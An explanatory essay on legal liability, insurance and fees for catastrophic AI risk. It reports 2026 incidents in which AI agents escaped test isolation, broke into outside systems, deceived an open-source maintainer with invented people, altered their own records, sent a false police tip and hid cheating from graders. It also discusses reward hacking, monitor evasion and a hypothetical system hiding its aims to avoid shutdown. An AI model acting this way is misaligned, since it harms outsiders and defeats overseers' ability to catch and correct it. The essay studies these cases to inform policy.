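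A respondent does best by answering honestly only if it expects most of the others to be honest, so Trout would have independent experts greatly outnumber developers. A small reward for honesty also wouldn't sway a developer that could cut its fee by $1 billion by understating the risk. Trout suggests making the reward very large, or leaving a developer's answers out of the calculation of its own fee. The second option would remove the developer's direct reason to understate the risk, but it might exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees. Trout would also fine developers for collusion, reward whistleblowers, and ban participants from surveying experts just before the official survey.

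The method rewards people for reporting what they believe, and experts who share a mistaken belief can all score well. Trout says the available studies are consistent with the theory but that more tests are needed.

### Taxing risk or suing over it

Weil thinks a tax suits climate change better than it suits AI, for which he favors liability. A ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, and governments can measure emissions, but it is much harder to trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, he argues, nobody can readily measure how much one developer's decision adds to the total risk, but when a system hurts someone, the victim can often trace the harm to that system and its developer.

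This is a good argument for making developers pay compensation for harm that has happened. It is a weaker argument for pull-forward damages, because nobody can trace a catastrophe that hasn't occurred. A jury setting N, the uninsurable harm expected from a system, would have to measure what Weil considers too difficult to measure for a tax.

An indemnity fee also needs an estimate of N. Under Trout's scheme, an agency and a panel of experts would make it before training, for every large system. Under Weil's, a jury would make it years later, with help from each side's experts, and only for systems that had hurt someone. The jury would know more about the particular system, but the panel would use the same method for everyone, and developers would know the fee before they decided what to build.

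If the panel overlooked a danger, every developer would pay too little for it until a later survey. A jury's mistake would directly affect only one defendant, though it might also change what other developers expected to pay.

### The nuclear precedent

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) deals with disasters that are very large but still insurable. Trout's model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited what American nuclear operators could owe after an accident and required them to insure up to that limit. He proposes similar rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that "cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses". The law might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of weapon involved or the effect on critical infrastructure.

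The developer's liability would be strict. It would also be exclusive, meaning that victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, a business that used the model. Exclusivity would reduce litigation and stop several companies from using up scarce insurance to cover the same accident. Liability would be capped, because premiums would otherwise be prohibitive. Trout thinks a cap much above $200 billion would lead developers to reduce their activity, but not to take more care.

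The words "easily could have caused" describe a near miss, so Trout and Weil agree that an incident can deserve special treatment because of what might have happened, but they disagree about what the developer should then pay. Under Trout's rule, if the clinical trial from Weil's example counted as a Critical AI Occurrence, the hundred patients would not have to prove negligence, but they would receive only $10 million for the harm they suffered. Weil would add $2 billion for the catastrophe the developer risked. Trout would collect for uninsurable risk separately, through the government's fee.

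Weil rejects the nuclear model because it leaves the public to bear losses above the cap. He thinks this may be tolerable for nuclear power, since regulators know how to make a reactor safe. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so he wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. A government fee would answer much of this objection if it accurately reflected the risk above the cap, but a flat fee would not.

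### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can make accidents more likely because a company takes less care when someone else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. But an insurer also has reasons to inspect its customers, charge the dangerous ones more and refuse to cover the worst. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews research on when these efforts outweigh moral hazard. By then he worked for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research.

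He finds the best prospects where a company could do catastrophic harm to people who aren't its customers. A product that often hurts its buyers will lose sales, so its maker already has a reason to fix it. The risk of a rare disaster that would harm strangers creates much less commercial pressure. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for frequent, minor pollution had little benefit or made things worse, while cover for disasters such as leaks from storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

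Clear, strict liability helps because insurers gain less from legal manoeuvres. Under negligence, an insurer can also save money by helping customers hide damaging records. Large policies help too, since an insurer that could lose a large sum on one accident has to study the risk before claims come in. The insurers with the best track records are specialists and mutuals, which are owned by the companies they insure.

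The nuclear industry provides evidence for both sides. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers who inspect power plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find. But it was already insuring operators when the Three Mile Island reactor partly melted down in 1979. Afterwards, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and they later tied it to a mutual insurer. The institute once got a utility's top executives fired by telling the board and the federal regulator about warnings the executives had ignored. The regulator could also revoke operators' licences, so insurance alone doesn't explain the industry's later improvement.

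Trout's earlier papers had treated judgment-proofness as the main reason to require insurance. In the 2025 paper, he was surprised to conclude that it matters less than the race for market share, the temptation to leave safety research to competitors, and founders' overconfidence. He estimated that a company could buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, a tenth of the cap he had discussed in 2024. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that much themselves, although many start-ups could not. He also thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash.

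Trout's finding applies to a $20 billion accident. No developer could pay damages for extinction, so the finding doesn't undermine Weil's case for charging for uninsurable harm. Trout expects insurance to reduce existential risk only to the extent that this risk rises and falls with the risk of smaller catastrophes. His own plan therefore relies on a correlation much like the one he doubted when he criticized Weil.

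Trout warns that a broad insurance requirement, with policies of around $100 million and many exclusions, would achieve little. He would instead require the few developers at the frontier to buy at least about $2 billion of cover against named catastrophes, including biological attacks and the failure of critical infrastructure, which insurers usually exclude. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at a premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit, but he expects the market to fail much above $500 million. He would therefore have the government encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers didn't.

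Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, argue that insurers will find it very hard to tell how risky a particular AI developer is. Trout accepts that this is a serious problem, but replies that an insurer can refuse cover unless the developer adopts specific safeguards, and that even a crude premium based on the scale of a business would discourage developers from deploying systems too widely. Such a premium would still give them little reason to make each system safer. His review of past disasters also found that insurers price known but uncertain dangers fairly well and do badly with dangers they haven't thought of. The attacks of 11 September 2001 caught them by surprise, as did the business closures during the Covid pandemic.

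### Developers who don't believe in the risk

Damages deter only people who think they might have to pay them. A developer convinced that its system is harmless expects to pay nothing, whether the award would be $2 billion or $200 billion. Competition may favour such developers. If several companies estimate a system's danger differently, the one with the lowest estimate will tend to build it first, even if most of the others are more accurate. Trout calls this a form of the winner's curse, the tendency for the highest bidder in an auction to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

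This is why Weil wants compulsory insurance as well as liability. Insurance would bring in what he calls "a more cautious decision-maker", and the required cover would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a system only if it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy, or persuaded investors to put up enough money to cover the liability.

Weil and colleagues add that insurers might have to cover liability for near misses, in which case developers would pay for pull-forward damages in advance through their premiums. In the clinical trial example, an insurer that put the chance of the $2.01 billion award at 5 per cent would charge at least $100 million, even if the developer put it at zero. To set the premium, the insurer would have to predict the jury's estimate of N and the chance of a successful lawsuit. Some states, including California, don't allow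 insurance against punitive damages, so a statute would have to change that rule.

An insurer has no more reason than a developer to care about losses it will never pay. If its policy covers up to $20 billion, it pays the same amount whether the award is $20 billion or $80 billion, and it pays nothing if humanity goes extinct. Another weakness of Weil's option of using investors' money is that the people who fund an optimistic developer may share its optimism. Trout would address a similar problem by barring developers from using "captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company.

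### Regulation and the gaps it leaves

A government can also control risk directly, by requiring safety tests or licences. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. They see tort law as filling the gap until the United States has serious AI regulation, and as a useful supplement afterwards. They think a developer could plausibly be liable under existing law if it asked its model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escaped and damaged millions of machines. Courts can also respond to dangers that regulators didn't foresee, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency.

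But they doubt that lawsuits can be the main safeguard. A woman whose bank password is stolen with the help of an AI system may never learn that AI was involved. Damage to elections doesn't fit easily into a claim for injury or lost property. Cases can take years or decades, and most settle before a court can clarify the law. Damages also leave the judgment-proof problem unsolved, whereas a regulator can order a precaution whether or not the company could pay for the damage from a disaster.

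Weil replies that pull-forward damages would deal with disasters too large to pay for, and that a legislature could announce the rules early instead of waiting for courts. He also disputes that liability would hold back innovation more than regulation would. If AI brings benefits that developers can't charge for, he would rather subsidize those benefits than excuse developers from paying for harm.

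He concedes, however, that liability would not cover election interference or a developer whose open release of a model pushed its competitors to take more risks, and that it might fail if developers moved abroad or governments took over AI development. He also concedes that some companies could not defend their models against hackers working for a foreign state, however much they stood to lose. He accepts that several of these cases may need rules or direct government help, but he wants liability at the centre of the system, with regulation filling its gaps.

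By June 2026, Ramakrishnan had become more critical of relying on tort law. He still defended negligence as the best basis for AI lawsuits, but in a summary for The ALI Adviser, a legal website, he called tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects because it rewards developers for staying ignorant or silent about new risks. He also called regulation in advance urgently necessary. A fee based on expert surveys could create the same incentive to stay ignorant or silent. Even if the agency ignored a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee, any new evidence of danger that the developer shared with other experts could still raise the fee.

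## Whether small AI incidents track catastrophic risk

Pull-forward damages work only if two conditions hold. First, systems that might cause a catastrophe must be likely to cause a smaller harm that the developer can pay for, or no plaintiff will sue the developer before the catastrophe. Second, precautions against these smaller harms must also reduce the risk of catastrophe, or developers will spend money on the wrong precautions.

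Either condition can hold without the other. A chatbot that often gives bad tax advice might prompt many lawsuits, but correcting its tax errors would do little to reduce a separate danger that it could help someone build a weapon. A tendency to deceive supervisors could lead to both a small fraud and a catastrophe, and removing it would prevent both, but a system with that tendency might never commit the small fraud that would prompt a lawsuit.

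Incident records offer some evidence of how often harm that courts could compensate would come before a catastrophe. They show how many failures hurt outsiders, and whether the models that behave worst in safety tests also cause the most trouble. To find out whether preventing small harms reduces large risks, researchers have to train a model out of one kind of misconduct and then check it for other kinds. Nobody can check the answer to either question against a real AI catastrophe, because none has happened.

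### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, could exploit software flaws. The agents ran without the usual safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. They went looking for the answers instead of solving the test as intended. They reached the internet on 8 July, guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July.

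In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) had already disclosed that the agents also used four accounts at four other online services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. The harm that damages could compensate was probably mostly the cost of investigating the breach and repairing the systems.

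Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff, and the people whose accounts or private data the agents used might also have claims. But Porcaro notes in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) that courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, not financial loss or stolen data. He thinks courts could extend strict liability to a case like this. Otherwise, a plaintiff would generally have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

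The two companies worked together on the investigation, and according to The Record, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. OpenAI's technical report mentions no claim for damages, though a victim could have made one later or settled privately.

The breach could have been much worse. The agents had administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and modified a private code repository. If they had planted malicious code in something the public downloads, it could have spread to many other companies. The damage might have been very expensive, but a plaintiff would need further evidence to show that it could have been uninsurable.

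OpenAI did not connect its agents with the breach until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. (Such delays also bear on q, the probability that someone detects an incident, traces it to the developer and wins in court.)

### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In ten runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, a figure Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting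 incident* (2026) also gives. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

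AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so it is hard to identify anyone with a substantial claim for damages. A victim might also have found it easier to sue AISI than Anthropic, because AISI had chosen to allow internet access and switch off the safeguards. If the maintainer had approved the code, though, it could have reached everyone who installed the software. AISI thought the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert.

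The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's own security staff noticed data leaving through an anonymity network, and they stopped all the runs within an hour.

### Claude on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases, some on American government websites. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, and reached data that should have required a fee or an access token. It had also used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of its own tools. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. A website owner might be able to claim an unpaid fee or the cost of checking a server, but not much more.

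On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) describes it as a made-up eyewitness account. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded, and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. If detectives had acted on it, they might have wasted time or questioned an innocent person, who could then have sued, but it is hard to see how the tip could have led to a catastrophe.

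Some earlier Claude incidents would support a lawsuit much better. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

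The company that lost records could claim the cost of restoring them, and its users might have privacy claims. Anthropic could try to shift some of the blame, because its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the three cases it disclosed in July to a misconfiguration in another firm's test environment. Anthropic found those cases by searching old transcripts, but did not find the fourth, from January, until August.

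Weil's formula would treat these incidents very differently from AISI's test, because an incident that harms nobody leads to no punitive damages, however alarming it is. Hanson's rule could produce a large sum even if the harm was zero. At least two of his conditions applied in AISI's test, since the system was an agent and deceived people on purpose. With M, his fixed sum, at $10 million and F at 4, those two conditions would bring damages to $160 million. But Hanson counts only conditions that contributed to a harm, and someone who suffered no loss would ordinarily have nothing to sue over.

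### How often near misses come first

By the end of July 2026, tests by OpenAI and Anthropic had led to at least five incidents in which models broke into outsiders' systems. This is some evidence against Trout's suspicion that courts would struggle to find suitable small harms. Today's systems do cause compensable incidents, and some of these incidents involve the deception and disregard for limits that people worry about in more powerful systems.

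The incidents also seem to reflect real differences between models. Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's test and for what Anthropic considered the most concerning of its own four cases. When Anthropic later simulated such situations, Mythos 5 was also the most willing of the tested models to attack outside parties or leave its test environment. An award based on these incidents would at least have penalized the developer of a model that behaved unusually badly.

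But all five break-ins happened in hacking tests with safeguards off. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of tests and training, using an automated scan to select 9.2 million for closer review. It found no other case as severe as the four. Payable incidents of this kind may therefore be common in badly isolated hacking tests and rare elsewhere.

A count of incidents can also mislead if each incident becomes more dangerous. OpenAI examined a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, its best-aligned to date, but warned that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related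 risk of any it had released. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* explains this with Anthropic's comparison to mountain guides, in which climbers follow an expert guide to more dangerous places.

Suppose an old model causes 100 incidents a year, each with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. A new model causes ten a year, but each has a 1-in-10,000 chance because the model is more capable and has access to more systems. The number of incidents falls by 90 per cent, while the yearly risk of catastrophe rises from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

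The more serious objection is that a capable, patient system would not cause any small harms before a large one. If a system had aims its developer would not accept, and understood that the developer would retrain it or shut it down for misbehaving, it would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed. Stealing a few credentials would gain it little and risk exposing it, so it would seem unusually reliable until the catastrophe.

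We can learn little about such a system from the 2026 incidents, because the models involved were reckless rather than patient. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that Claude had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were trying to solve the test. There were some hints of concealment, though. The agent in AISI's test edited its own record, and OpenAI's models sometimes tried to hide cheating from automated graders. In Anthropic's follow-up questions, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that its actions might have done harm when told that no outside observer would see the answers.

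Hanson's view that partial failures will outnumber complete ones is plausible for the first systems with dangerous aims, since some would probably be bad at hiding those aims. The view becomes less reassuring as systems get better at recognising when people are watching. If developers learn from the early systems only how to stop obvious misbehaviour, later systems could be harder to catch.

Suppose two AI systems each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so that N, the expected uninsurable harm, is $10 billion for each. One system is careless and has a 1-in-2 chance of causing a near miss first. The other is patient and has a 1-in-2,000 chance. If a court awards pull-forward damages of N after a near miss, the careless system's developer expects to pay $5 billion and the patient system's developer $5 million. The patient system would then be far cheaper to release,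 although it is just as likely to cause a catastrophe. A court could correct for this by dividing N by the chance of a near miss, but the award for the patient system would be $20 trillion, which nobody could pay.

Weil concedes that his framework would not work very well if near misses are rare, which is one reason he would want a regulator that could stop training or deployment. Compulsory insurance might help if a developer wrongly thinks near misses are unlikely, but not if the developer is right.

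He adds that the rule's effect depends on how common a developer's leaders expect near misses to be. If they see a 30 per cent chance of a near miss that would cost $1 billion, they should be willing to spend up to $300 million to eliminate that chance. They will have spent the money whether or not a near miss would otherwise have happened, so the rule can be working well even when no incidents occur.

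The events of July 2026 should have made developers expect more incidents. Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not warned it of misconduct this severe. But a developer will expect to save money by making its system safer only if it believes that a safer system is less likely to cause an incident. And if several years passed without an award, developers might reasonably conclude that near misses were rare or that victims seldom sued, and take less care.

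### Removing the incident but not the cause

Weil worries about developers who would eliminate near misses without doing much about the catastrophic risk. They could do this without bad intent. A developer sees an incident, finds out how it happened and blocks that route, which is normally sensible.

OpenAI did this shortly before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, but they decided they didn't need to stop the test. After the agents overloaded a software service and took it offline, OpenAI rebuilt it on 5 and 6 July and blocked the weaknesses the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another weakness and were back on the internet.

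The repairs removed the opportunities OpenAI knew about, but the agents still tended to look for new ones. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded this, because a model could earn a positive score by probing its surroundings and finding a way around a broken task or a lack of the right tools. Cheating and out-of-bounds probing increased during training runs that contributed to the research model. The test probably made matters worse, since 198 of its 898 tasks were ones no model had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on their improvised message board.

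Blocking dangerous actions can still be worthwhile. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, and that the safeguards on a publicly released model would have stopped the three incidents it studied most closely. Better isolation during tests can prevent large escapes as well as small ones, but it does little about how the same model will behave after release, when customers give it access to email, money or computer systems. One set of Anthropic's monitors that read a model's written reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

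In the earlier $80 billion example, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that an incident will lead to a successful lawsuit. The developer's expected punitive damages are then $40 billion. A filter that blocks nearly all visible incidents reduces that chance to 5 per cent and the expected damages to $4 billion. The filter would save the developer $36 billion in expected damages even if the risk of extinction stayed the same.

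### What elasticity measures

Weil includes elasticity in his formula to reduce this temptation. Injuries that a developer can prevent without reducing the larger danger have a low elasticity, so they should lead to smaller punitive awards.

In the $80 billion example, a dollar of injury from deception brings five times the punitive damages of a dollar of injury from ordinary errors, which gives lawyers a reason to look for deception cases.

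An injury's elasticity depends on which precaution the court considers. The following numbers are invented, but they resemble the choice OpenAI faced in July:

| Precaution | Cost | Fall in payable injury | Fall in uninsurable risk | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the known route | $1 million | 50% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Retrain the model | $60 million | 50% | 40% | 0.8 |

Weil has said he would base the elasticity on the most cost-effective measures the developer could have taken to reduce the injury further. If no one has blocked the route, blocking it is the cheapest way to prevent half the injuries, so the elasticity is 0.02. If the developer has already blocked every route it knows about and the system still hurts someone, retraining may be the cheapest measure left, and the elasticity for the remaining injuries would then be 0.8. Under this approach, cheap repairs could save a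 developer some lawsuits, but the injuries that still occurred would count as better evidence of the underlying danger.

Weil's published formula does not fully achieve this, because it divides an injury's elasticity by the average elasticity. If all of a system's injuries have the same elasticity, the developer owes all of N whether that elasticity is 0.02 or 0.8.

Weil has also said that punitive damages should be available only to the extent that precautions against the injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. Multiplying by the injury's own elasticity would fit that limit better. In the $80 billion example, where the average elasticity is 0.4, the total would fall to $32 billion. A developer would then gain less by suppressing incidents with little connection to catastrophe, but it would no longer pay for the whole risk.

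### Whether training against one failure prevents others

Precautions against small failures are more likely to reduce catastrophic risk if small failures and catastrophes have the same causes. The investigations of 2026 suggest that many of the small failures share a cause. AISI found that its agents pursued their goal persistently, and OpenAI found that persistence amplified its models' misconduct. Anthropic described most of the cases it disclosed in October as forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. A developer that taught its models when to stop might prevent many kinds of incident at once, but it is unclear whether this would also restrain a system with dangerous aims of its own.

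An experiment Anthropic published in November 2025 provides some evidence that small failures can lead to larger ones. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, an experimental model trained on real coding tasks began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. Anthropic traced this behaviour to reward hacking, in which the model earned high scores by cheating. This suggests that preventing cheating early could also prevent more serious misconduct, but training a model to stop cheating would not necessarily undo the other changes once they have occurred.

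After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic tested several models in a simulation that recreated features of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The improvement appeared on a test held out from training, so the models had learned more than how to pass the exercises used in training.

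This is encouraging, but it does not measure elasticity. The rate of harmful action fell by roughly 60 per cent, but nobody knows how much the risk of catastrophe fell. The models also differed in many ways besides this training, and Anthropic did not find a single root cause for the bias.

Other work suggests that a model can improve on a known test and still fail in new situations. Anthropic's researchers found that leading models would take harmful actions in invented scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. The company later reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, but its newer case studies describe agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person to act for them. Progress on the blackmail tests therefore did not remove every related failure, though the training may still have generalised, since the new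 failures might have been more common without it.

The elasticity can depend on where a model is used. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI tried to reproduce the Hugging Face breach and found that giving a model the instructions and software from its coding product cut the model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure by more than 99 per cent. For customers using that product, the risk of catastrophe might fall by a similar proportion, which would make the elasticity close to 1. But the breach happened in internal research, where OpenAI did not use those protections. If most of the catastrophic risk comes from internal research, the elasticity could be close to zero.

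Researchers could estimate elasticity more directly by training copies of one model in different ways and testing each copy on serious misconduct that the training did not cover. Suppose the original model repeats an incident in 40 per cent of trials and sabotages its overseers in 10 per cent. Narrow training against the incident reduces those rates to 4 per cent and 9 per cent. The incident rate falls by 90 per cent and the sabotage rate by 10 per cent, so the elasticity is about 0.11. If broader training instead reduces the original rates to 10 per cent and 4 per cent, they fall by 75 per cent and 60 per cent, and the elasticity is 0.8.

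A court would still have to assume that sabotage in a test is a good proxy for real-world catastrophic risk. That assumption is weakest for a model that can recognise a test and behave differently in it. In Anthropic's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the company was cautious about what the results implied for the real world.

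## Whether a court could estimate the expected catastrophic harm

Even if small incidents and catastrophes have the same causes, a jury applying Weil's formula must estimate N, the expected uninsurable harm from a system, in dollars. To calculate N, the jury would multiply the chance of each catastrophe the system might cause by the harm it would do, then add up the results. Courts and agencies have long experience of putting a dollar value on deaths, and their values differ by a factor of less than a hundred, apart from one legal rule that would set the value at zero. They have much less evidence for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and experts' estimates of it can easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

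### The price of a life

American agencies base the value of a statistical life mainly on the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. *Dollars and Death* (Posner and Sunstein, 2004) gives an example in which employers must pay workers an extra $600 on average to take a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Ten thousand such workers would receive $6 million in total, and one would be expected to die, so the value of a statistical life is $6 million.

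This method is reasonably suited to a small risk of extinction. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million risk is valued at $10 per person, or $80 billion for 8 billion people. Nobody has to imagine being paid for the certain loss of all those lives, which at the same rate would come to $80 quadrillion, hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. But the studies mostly cover risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Someone who would accept $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 risk would probably want far more than $100,000 for a 1-in-100 risk, and might refuse any amount. The usual figure of $10 million a life is therefore probably too low for large risks.

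The $10 million figure is also slightly out of date. The US Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At that value, extinction would cost about $114 quadrillion.

Both figures are American, and most of the 8 billion people live in poorer countries, where people usually accept less money to bear a risk. A court that used local values would reach a much lower total, but would have to justify valuing an Indian farmer's life below a Californian's. Posner and Sunstein report that American tort law already tends to value foreigners less when they die outside the United States, because courts defer to the law of the place of death.

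Pressman (2021), in *Hedonic-Loss Damages That Optimally Deter*, rejects the statistical-life method because it makes damages depend on the victim's wealth. He would start with the happiness the victim lost and convert it into money according to the wealth of the person who might cause the death. An extra dollar usually matters less to the rich, so a rich defendant would presumably pay more for the same death. This would remove the difference between the farmer and the Californian, but it would make damages depend on the defendant's wealth, which Polinsky and Shavell think leads to too much care. It is also unclear how to apply the method to a corporation, which has no happiness of its own.

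### What wrongful-death law would pay

Weil's awards substitute for the compensation a developer would owe after a catastrophe if anyone could collect it. Taken literally, this means a court should value deaths as existing tort law does, and tort law mostly excludes what the dead person lost.

Under the old common law, nobody could recover damages for a wrongful death. In the nineteenth century, many states passed two kinds of statute to change this. A wrongful-death statute lets relatives claim for the support they would have received. A survival statute lets the dead person's estate claim for losses suffered before death, such as hospital bills and wages. Neither kind usually provides damages for the lost years of life. According to Posner and Sunstein, only Arkansas, Connecticut, Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico allowed damages for that loss in 2004. *Legal Decisions Involving Hedonic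 Damages* lists a 1979 case in which a federal appeals court held that only a living person could recover for lost enjoyment of life.

If someone dies painlessly and had no spouse, dependents or future income, a court may therefore award no more than the cost of the funeral. Posner and Sunstein point out that this group includes many retired and homeless people, and children in states that count only the loss to dependents.

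Weil said on AXRP that an instant and painless extinction would involve no hospital bills, no pain, no wages lost before death and no bereaved relatives. Damages would therefore be higher for a disaster that killed one parent in every family than for one that killed everybody, because the first would leave children without a parent's support.

Weil's conclusion that the damages would be zero is strongest in states that measure the loss to dependents. Some states instead measure the loss to the estate, roughly what the victim would have earned minus what he would have spent on himself. That figure could be above zero for most working adults even after extinction, although no heirs would remain to claim it.

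Real awards are higher than the formal rules suggest, because juries have wide discretion and little guidance. Posner and Sunstein looked at 2001 verdicts in a sample of large American counties and found a mean of about $3.8 million and a median of $961,000. In a separate, less scientific collection, awards ranged from nothing to $50 million, including $10,000 for a 77-year-old who died in an accident involving a train and a car, and $18.2 million after a car crash. At $1 million a life, extinction would cost $8 quadrillion, a tenth of the figure that regulators' methods give.

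Economists who see damages as a price for risk think the present rule is a mistake. A driver who kills a pensioner takes away years she valued, and if the law charges nothing for them, drivers have less reason to be careful. An article in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, says that leaving out this loss makes tort law "an incomplete pricing system". But it also says there is little sign that the common law will change, because courts think of damages as a remedy and no payment can undo a death.

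Weil describes two ways around the problem. State legislatures could amend their wrongful-death statutes to include the value of a person's life to that person, or courts could decide, without new legislation, that punitive damages need not exactly match the compensation that would have been due. Still, a developer's lawyers would certainly argue for zero, and a statute that set a sum for each life would give courts a basis to reject that argument. One model is the fund for victims of the 11 September attacks, whose rules set non-economic losses at $250,000 for each victim, plus $100,000 for each surviving spouse and child. At $250,000 a life, the damages for extinction would be $2 quadrillion.

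### Counting people who have not been born

None of these totals includes future generations. Weil wants developers to behave as if they would bear the loss of "all future civilization", but his numerical examples leave it out.

The effect on N depends on the rate at which a court discounts future losses. About 130 million babies are born each year. If births would otherwise continue at that pace forever, and each life is worth $10 million at birth, extinction would cost a further $1.3 quadrillion a year. At an annual discount rate of r, the total value of those losses today is $1.3 quadrillion divided by r.

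| Discount rate | Future lives | Present and future lives | N for a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future lives not counted | $0 | $80 quadrillion | $80 billion |
| 7% | $19 quadrillion | $99 quadrillion | $99 billion |
| 3% | $43 quadrillion | $123 quadrillion | $123 billion |
| 1% | $130 quadrillion | $210 quadrillion | $210 billion |
| 0.1% | $1,300 quadrillion | $1,380 quadrillion | $1.4 trillion |

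American agencies have long used discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent for other purposes, and at those rates counting future generations adds between a quarter and a half to N. Without discounting, the total has no limit unless the court also decides how long humanity would have lasted. If it chooses a million years, N for a one-in-a-million risk is about $1.3 quadrillion, more than ten times the world's annual output.

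Many philosophers think it is arbitrary to discount a death just because it happens later. Others doubt that people who never exist have lost anything. A jury can't settle that dispute, and tort law gives it little reason to try, because someone who is never conceived has no claim. Weil's reasoning about compensation therefore supports leaving future generations out of the estimate, even though his aim of making developers bear the whole loss supports including them.

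### How much depends on the probability

The next table gives N for different chances of extinction, counting only people alive today.

| Chance of extinction | $1 million a life | $10 million a life | $14.2 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | $8 million | $80 million | $114 million |
| 1 in 100 million | $80 million | $800 million | $1.1 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | $800 million | $8 billion | $11.4 billion |
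| 1 in 1 million | $8 billion | $80 billion | $114 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $80 billion | $800 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $800 billion | $8 trillion | $11.4 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $8 trillion | $80 trillion | $114 trillion |

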